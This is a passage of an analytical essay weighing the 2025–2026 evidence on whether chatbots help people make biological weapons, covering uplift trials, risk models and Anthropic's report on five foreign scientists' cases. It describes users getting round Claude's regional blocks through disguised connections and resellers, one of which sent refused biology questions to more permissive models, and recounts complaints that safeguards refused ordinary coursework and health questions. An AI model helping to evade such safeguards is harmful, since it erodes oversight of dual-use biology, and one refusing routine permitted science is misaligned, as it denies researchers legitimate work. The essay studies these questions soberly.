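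So few people finished that the trial had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The actual rate without models was under 7 percent. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would have meant about nine successes in the model group instead of the actual four.

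After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a sizeable benefit, though they put the probability of a positive effect at 85 percent. Using the same model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole sequence of three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would overstate the estimated effect.

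The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it finished cell culture about six days sooner. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps follow one another and a group that leads early will tend to stay ahead. Together with the cell culture result, it still makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

The study's funding also matters. Hong and colleagues list their funders as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit; and the Packard Foundation. They say the funders advised on the design but did not control it. They also thank Anjali Gopal, the first author of the 2023 hackathon paper, who by then worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Forum, together with Sentinel Bio.

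The sponsors were willing to pay for a trial that might contradict the warnings, which is modest evidence of their sincerity. It is only modest because a finding that chatbots are not much help to would-be attackers is also convenient for companies that sell chatbots.

### Novices at a computer

Another study that February, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. It tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer ("in silico"), including the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models.

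The study had two groups. In the first, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Comparing each person's results with and without models controls for ability. In the second, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming skill did longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The models were from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

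| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A DNA fragment design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | No baseline |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No baseline |

Models multiplied novices' odds of being right by 4.16, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The headline claim that they made novices 4.16 times as accurate is therefore wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. This fits an odds ratio, since the odds at 5 percent are 0.053, and 4.16 times that is 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of 18 percent. The increase in accuracy is still large, and it lies above the whole range that Hong and colleagues considered likely for a laboratory task.

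Novices using models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The comparison favors the novices, because Zhang and colleagues gave them ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Only ten novices answered the written questions, which is a very small sample regardless of how many questions they answered.

The long-form virology task, in the last row of the table, is the exception. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that the task was based on, and people with models did no better than people without. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped, although they also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version. If they are right, the models' advantage elsewhere in the table came from finding and sorting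 published information.

Zhang and colleagues infer that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use, because nearly 90 percent of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards. But a question about a failed virology experiment looks like ordinary science, and a model that refused such questions would be useless to virologists. Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one model that Anthropic had released under its stricter protections, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence about whether those protections work.

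### Why the two results differ

Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct answers, which the models could often produce by themselves. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who were using models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with models scored 25 percent. A participant could therefore improve a great deal by copying, and the researchers found that people who deferred more to the models did better. In a laboratory, a participant can't succeed by handing in the model's answer, because the cells have to be alive.

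Physical skill is an obvious part of the difference. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone handle cells without contaminating them probably teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

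But physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because the novices did better than expected at cell culture, the task researchers had thought would depend on it most. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it. Far more people failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assembling DNA is partly intellectual, since participants had to work out which fragments and reagents to use, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, and their requests were correct about as often.

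This is less reassuring than the usual argument about tacit knowledge. Better models might not have helped much if poor manual skill had caused most of the failures, but newer models and specialised tools can fix mistakes in sequence analysis. Hong and colleagues mention a biology system released since the trial that makes far fewer of these mistakes. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

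The user's skill mattered too, because an expert can tell when a model is wrong and knows what to ask next, while a novice often can't do either. Transformer's summary of expert tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 said that the models speed up experts but can confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, although dying cells are much easier to photograph than to describe. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not get clearly better results at cell culture. More practice with chatbots might eventually help novices, but the trial found no evidence that it did within eight weeks.

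Neither study reproduces what an attacker would have to do. The laboratory trial made the work easier by supplying the building, equipment and materials and by splitting it into separate tasks. The eight-week limit may have made success harder, since a determined person could carry on for a year.

### From test scores to expected deaths

Even a perfect uplift study would not show how many more attacks to expect. Righetti (2025) tried to estimate this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also produced the policy paper that 1a3orn audited. He is also a senior author on the laboratory trial. He considered one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus that starts an epidemic.

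His model multiplies estimates of how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely the virus would be to spread, and how many people would then die. He asked what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people write satisfactory attack plans.

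Righetti's model includes about 20 million such graduates. If the share who could make a virus rises from 1 to 11 percent, their number rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million. He also assumed that a graduate's yearly chance of trying would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. For people with doctorates in laboratory biology, he assumed that ability would only double and willingness would stay the same. Overall, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new defences.

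| | Without the AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters, whom Righetti surveyed with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. Their medians are close to his, but the ranges in brackets are very wide. The top of his range for the AI scenario is nearly 90 times the bottom. The close medians are weaker confirmation than they look, because the reviewers could see his report and there were only 11 of them.

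The difference can still matter for policy. Righetti valued his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level OpenAI's rules define as severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per life, which is below that level. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open models was much higher than either, mainly because he had in mind a pandemic as deadly as COVID, while Righetti assumed about 2.5 million deaths if a virus spread widely.

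Capability tests cannot check the least certain numbers in this chain, such as whether three or six graduates in 100 million would attempt such an attack in a given year. That rate depends on motives rather than biology, and biological attacks have been too rare to provide good data. Forecasters can also be wrong about things that are much easier to measure. The experts and superforecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's results expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the models did not.

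Righetti defined his scenario as the result of a randomised trial, so it can be tested, and the laboratory trial is a rough check. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's. The 95 percent interval for that difference is about −10 to +7 points, which excludes an increase of 10 points. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models doubled a novice's small chance of success, but it is fairly good evidence that they didn't produce the jump in Righetti's scenario, at least within eight weeks. The participants weren't quite the graduates he had in mind, but their virus was harmless and they didn't have to obtain their own materials, which should have made the work easier.

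The planning half of the scenario requires a plan that a panel like RAND's would call satisfactory. None of RAND's teams produced one in 2023, and every participant in Anthropic's 2025 trial made critical mistakes. On the public evidence, the models of mid-2025 had not brought about either half of the scenario. The models of 2026 are considerably better at biology, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

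## The argument in 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a new kind of evidence in the form of accounts of scientists abroad who had broken the company's rules by using Claude for biology that could be dangerous. The reactions showed how much the argument had changed since 2023. Critics now asked whether the company was exaggerating and whether its precautions were hindering science. Few still claimed that the warnings about biology were a cover for a fear of extinction, partly because people at Anthropic now stated that fear openly.

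### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, and the scientists in all five cases got around the restriction with disguised connections or unauthorised resellers. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It believed that no private company had published evidence like this before.

| Subject | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
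|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Helped edit research papers | Blocked an earlier grant application, but not the editing |
| Bird flu | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Kept the researcher on older, weaker models |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
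| Venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software, with drugs as the stated goal | Let most of it through |
| Toxins | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | Let most of it through |

News headlines such as The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) made this sound more dramatic. In three of the five cases, Claude did most of what the scientists asked, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. The developer of the reseller platform in the chikungunya case returned within days. Anthropic also described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

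Another caveat was misapplied. Anthropic had written that evaluations give evidence of what a model can do, but can't show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applied this caveat about evaluations to the five cases, which Anthropic had published to help fill that gap in the evidence.

The cases don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic judged that its older models had given the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of time, but a laboratory equipped to handle dangerous viruses presumably has people who can write one. The 2023 warnings were mostly about novices and small groups, whereas the users in these cases were trained researchers, several with links to a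 state.

It is debatable how much their secrecy shows. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly essays about risky research in his field, complained that none of the experts in the press coverage had mentioned the secrecy, and thought conscientious researchers wouldn't act this way. But a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, even correcting their English. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

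Two other details are more suspicious. The reseller's developer built a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would have refused them, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Even these could be innocent, since the developer may have been irritated by needless refusals and the researcher may have wanted to protect unpublished work.

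Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence that state-linked researchers doing work with possible military uses want American models and will go to some trouble to get them, but not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases support this modest conclusion.

### How scientists read the cases

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, reviewed the report before its release. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed.

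Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, was more careful. Wain-Hobson quotes him as saying it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme. He would want to look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic had withheld nearly all of this, so Koblentz is right that outsiders can't settle the question from the public evidence.

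According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Researchers often study mutations that already occur in nature, which can help them understand how a virus causes disease or how to treat it. According to Wain-Hobson, Andersen also worried that a company could decide on its own that a line of research was dangerous and "just shut it down".

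Marc Eloit, a virologist who retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, saw nothing in Anthropic's examples that required AI. This is essentially 1a3orn's principle of substitution. But Eloit thought AI put such methods within reach of more people, and he considered the risk that it would find entirely new ways to make viruses more harmful "very real".

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought that today's chatbots had a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, according to a New York Times analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos. He expected that specialised models trained directly on biological data could change that. He also welcomed Anthropic's monitoring and said that if the company's account was accurate, its staff seemed to be trying to act responsibly.

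In the same analysis, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that a chatbot offers a malicious user much more than a web search does because the user can keep coming back with questions whenever something goes wrong. This is the SecureBio author's argument about a cheap tutor. The five cases don't test it, but the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models tested a version of it, and those models helped novices little, if at all.

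Kevin Esvelt, whose 2023 classroom exercise had been widely cited, was the most alarmed. In a long statement that September, quoted in Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". He conceded that AI wasn't there yet. But he wrote that he had already learned from a language model of a new form of biological weapon he hadn't realised was possible, which the model had described by combining knowledge from specialities he didn't know well.

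Outsiders can't check Esvelt's account, which is one expert's experience without any comparison, and he has good reason not to publish the details. If he is right, though, the argument changes, because Sandbrink had expected language models mainly to help beginners, while Esvelt described one extending what an expert knew. The September cases were also about experts, and the best evidence on novices in the lab was a null result. People who now worry mainly about experts may have good reasons, but Amodei's and Alstott's warnings drew attention to the danger of wider access. A danger to which experts contribute is a different one and needs its own evidence.

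Esvelt had gone public before. That April, Gabriel Dance reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* on alarming chatbot conversations that Esvelt had shared. Dance described him as "something of a Cassandra" in his field, a reference to the mythical prophet whose true warnings nobody believed.

Wain-Hobson noticed that people from security and public health tended to see danger in the five cases, while academics tended to play it down. Both groups have something at stake, since virologists may face new limits on their experiments and biosecurity specialists work in a field that grows when people are worried. The dispute also predates chatbots. Scientists have argued since about 2012 over whether anyone should do experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and Wain-Hobson was glad to see a company raise the alarm about them. Some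 reactions to Anthropic's cases are therefore better evidence of people's views on virology than of their views on AI.

### Sceptics with laboratory experience

Earlier in 2026, Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* began a series based on interviews with people who had worked in biosecurity for decades. She wanted to know why biological attacks are so rare. By her count, the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only such attack to kill anyone since the 1980s.

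Her answer is partly that biological weapons are hard to make and partly that they're bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side in advance would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack works better. AI makes some steps of a biological attack easier, she wrote, but it makes the alternatives easier too, so it doesn't yet change an attacker's choice very much. An uplift study can't detect this effect. A model could double people's success at making a virus without causing any extra biological attacks if it also made bombs easier to build.

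Inglesby's caution applies to her starting point. Nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the police stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too difficult. A tool that reduced the difficulty could matter a lot if difficulty was what mainly stopped people, but it would matter much less if most people never wanted such a weapon.

Olvera's experts also disagreed with each other. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in American universities have the ability and equipment to misuse a viral genome. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and applied three filters:

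- one in ten knows how to carry out a particularly difficult step
- one in ten laboratories has the right equipment
- one in a hundred people can use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough

Multiplying these leaves 40 to 70 people, about one-hundredth of Sharkey's estimate. The two men disagreed mainly about how difficult that step is and whether anyone would notice the work, and decades of laboratory experience evidently don't settle the matter.

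A chatbot that taught everyone the missing step would remove the first of Montague's filters. The total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people, because the need for equipment and unsupervised access would still exclude everyone else. The absolute increase would be small, and how much it matters depends on how many of those people would ever want to kill anyone.

Olvera said little about motives. She wrote that the people who understand the risk best mostly don't write about it in public, and that advocacy groups fill the gap, whose incentives push them toward worst cases. This claim about skewed attention is similar to 1a3orn's complaint about funding, and it could be true even if the advocates are completely sincere. Her acknowledgements suggest that the two camps were on good terms, since she thanked Steve Newman, who had earlier written a guide to preventing AI-assisted pandemics.

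A bioengineer writing in the security magazine War on the Rocks rejected both sides. The article describes an "AI doomer" model in which a superhuman AI invents a virus so deadly that civilisation collapses. The author, who grew live poliovirus from mail-order DNA as a 19-year-old intern, thought that current tools can modify known viruses but can't invent one from scratch, and that a trained technician would still have to make any such virus. But the author also criticised biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, and said their dismissiveness breeds complacency. AI already beats experts at certain design tasks, and the number of people needed for such work is falling.

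The article is awkward for advocates who use biology to argue for slowing down general-purpose AI. The author thought pacing the most advanced models, or adding stronger safeguards to them, would probably do much less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. The tools that matter most for biological design are specialised, cheap to make and mostly come from elsewhere. The author would rather screen DNA orders and prepare for pandemics of known viruses. Dean Ball had made a similar argument in 2024, before there was much evidence about either kind of model.

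### A complaint about company conduct

The angriest criticism of the year came from a working biologist, writing anonymously as a guest author in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. In June the US government had used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, and the company took it down. The biologist thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself, because shortly after the release Amodei had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for government powers to block dangerous models.

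The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about cyberattacks, and the biologist feared that biology would be next. They called Anthropic's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". They complained that Fable 5's safeguards would block questions about undergraduate coursework or a person's own health, and argued that requiring every new model to meet the same standard could hold back new treatments for decades.

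The essay also attacks Anthropic's competence. Amodei had suggested that AI could soon replace many slow steps in clinical trials. The biologist found this so misguided that they doubted whether the company understood biology well enough to judge its dangers. But knowing little about clinical trials is weak evidence that a company misunderstands biosecurity, and Anthropic employed biosecurity specialists, including Anjali Gopal from the hackathon study.

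The biologist's better point was that progress in biology depends on slow experiments with living things, which no amount of intelligence can replace. This is a version of the blocker principle, and it should limit weapons research as much as medicine. But the obstacle is shrinking in some areas. According to the War on the Rocks author, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. A small team now needs far fewer experiments.

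The biologist portrays Amodei as naive about what governments do with new powers, rather than cunning, and never suggests that Anthropic invented the biological danger to hide a fear of extinction. They object to the burdens on science, a concern others shared. According to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026), some scientists had warned in April that tighter limits could slow medical research.

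Matt's Biodefense's *Five Things* (2026) reported in July that the government had let Fable 5 return after about three weeks. Anthropic later responded to some of the criticism. When it released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in September, it said that the safeguards would flag fewer harmless requests, although the figure it gave was for cybersecurity. It also announced a programme, developed with the government, to give approved scientists access to another model's advanced biological abilities. A company set on exaggerating the danger would have had less reason to do this, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because it sells to biologists.

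Other critics thought the September report was advertising. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* compared AI companies' constant hints about how clever their products are to elevator music, though it found this report insightful. The complaint about verification is fair, but the report is odd as advertising because Anthropic admits in it that safeguards missed a good deal, that banned users came back, and that its older models gave only limited help.

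It is hard to accuse Anthropic of concealing a fear of extinction that its senior staff discuss on social media. Two days before the report came out, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's research on controlling AI, replied that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade.

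Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. A supporter of the pretext charge could use this remark, which resembles what Soares had said about advocates in Washington and comes from someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Coxon was describing people who understate their fear of AI. He didn't say that they talked about biological risk instead, or that they doubted the biological danger.

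Philipp Hennig, a professor at the University of Tübingen, questioned whether Amodei was as worried about humanity's survival as he claimed, since the head of a leading AI company could do more concrete things about it than ask for global coordination. Unlike the pretext charge, this criticism cast doubt on the fear of extinction itself. Hennig was also irritated by the "arrogant secrecy" of people who hint at internal findings.

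Politicians openly linked the two subjects. According to Common Dreams, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, responded to the disclosure by saying "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". A ban on superintelligence would not have prevented any of the five cases, which involved ordinary versions of Claude, some more than a year old. A critic could fairly call this a poor argument for his bill, but it isn't a pretext, because Casar says what he wants. Anthropic (2026) was similarly open in a policy framework that June, which asks for testing and disclosure rules for AI developers and, separately, public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

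### Biorisk without the fear of runaway AI

By 2026 many people who had never campaigned about human extinction were worried about AI and biology. In a February commentary, RAND noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed defensive measures and that Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review prioritised chemical and biological defence. The administration had earlier cancelled Biden's rule on DNA orders, so it was not simply continuing his policy.

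Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026. According to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, the bill would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders, and to keep records that could help investigators. Such screening was still largely voluntary in the United States at the time. The bill places no limits on AI models, so it would not help bring about the rules that people worried about extinction usually want.

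An open letter in June called for similar legislation. Its supporters included executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to the War on the Rocks article, former heads of US military departments. Some of these executives also fear extinction from AI. Like Alstott's support for DNA screening, their support for the letter is evidence against a pretext. But AI companies also have a purely commercial reason to favor screening, because DNA suppliers would pay for it.

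Others wanted the law to go further. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, complained that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protected the public. One section of her article is headed "I am very, very worried."

The economics writer Noah Smith is the clearest example of someone who came to fear AI-assisted biology by a different route. In an August essay in Noahpinion, he wrote that he was "fairly calm about most AI risks" but not this one. He imagined an angry teenager in 2029 who asks a chatbot without safeguards to help destroy the human race. In his story, the AI follows the teenager's instructions without ever escaping control, and civilisation collapses.

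Smith's example of the teenager is also a reply to Olvera's argument that viruses make bad weapons, because someone who wants everyone dead doesn't care that a virus is impossible to aim. Such people are rare, and Olvera accepted that new kinds of attacker could emerge, so the disagreement is largely about how rare such attackers will remain and how much they could do alone.

Smith put the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation at about 10 percent, "off the top of my head", and gave no method or time span. In his story about 90 percent of people die, so with eight billion people that works out to 720 million expected deaths. Spread over 50 years, that would be around 14 million a year, about a thousand times Righetti's estimate of 14,000. Righetti assumed a virus that might kill 2.5 million people if it spread widely, while Smith assumed one unlike anything in modern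 experience. Nearly all of the gap comes from that assumption, which no uplift study has tested.

Smith also had a complaint about AI safety advocates, but it was the reverse of the pretext charge. He thought the prominent ones concentrated on stopping superintelligence and paid too little attention to the specific ways AI might kill people, especially through biology. Smith was a sympathetic reader, so he would probably have noticed if biorisk had been their main public argument.

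### Who changed their mind

Hardly anyone seems to have publicly withdrawn a position from 2023 or 2024. The closest anyone came in 2026 was a partial shift by the futurist Ramez Naam, who thought that doomsday viruses were too difficult even for AI. Smith debated him and reported in Noahpinion that none of his arguments about the danger changed Naam's mind. Naam took the subject more seriously only when Smith turned to defences, such as controls on DNA-making machines, early-warning systems, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. If Smith's account of his own debate is accurate, Naam shifted because he found precautions he could support, not because of new evidence about models.

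RAND's publications changed more than most. Its January 2024 report concluded that attack planning was beyond the abilities of the models it tested. The February 2026 commentary says that the barriers to engineering a pandemic "have been lowered". It opens with Rocco Casagrande taking a sealed container of test tubes to a White House office building in 2023, to brief officials on what a chatbot had told him. According to the commentary, the briefing showed officials how rapidly AI "had collapsed the barriers" to making devastating biological weapons.

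That is badly overstated as a description of 2023, and neither RAND's own experiment nor the OpenAI study that Casagrande co-wrote supports it. RAND is a large institute whose researchers can disagree, so the commentary isn't an official reversal. But it shows that, even after the null results, people still made current evidence sound stronger than it was.

Anthropic's position changed as its models improved. In 2025 it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic training. In September 2026 it wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its latest models. The two statements don't conflict because they concern different users, but they make it harder for a reader to tell which danger the company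 has in mind.

The February laboratory trial produced the strongest null result so far, but critics appear to have seldom used it to question anyone's sincerity. The War on the Rocks article called it the most compelling test of whether chatbots can replace hands-on laboratory training, and cited it as a reason to focus on skilled technicians and DNA suppliers.
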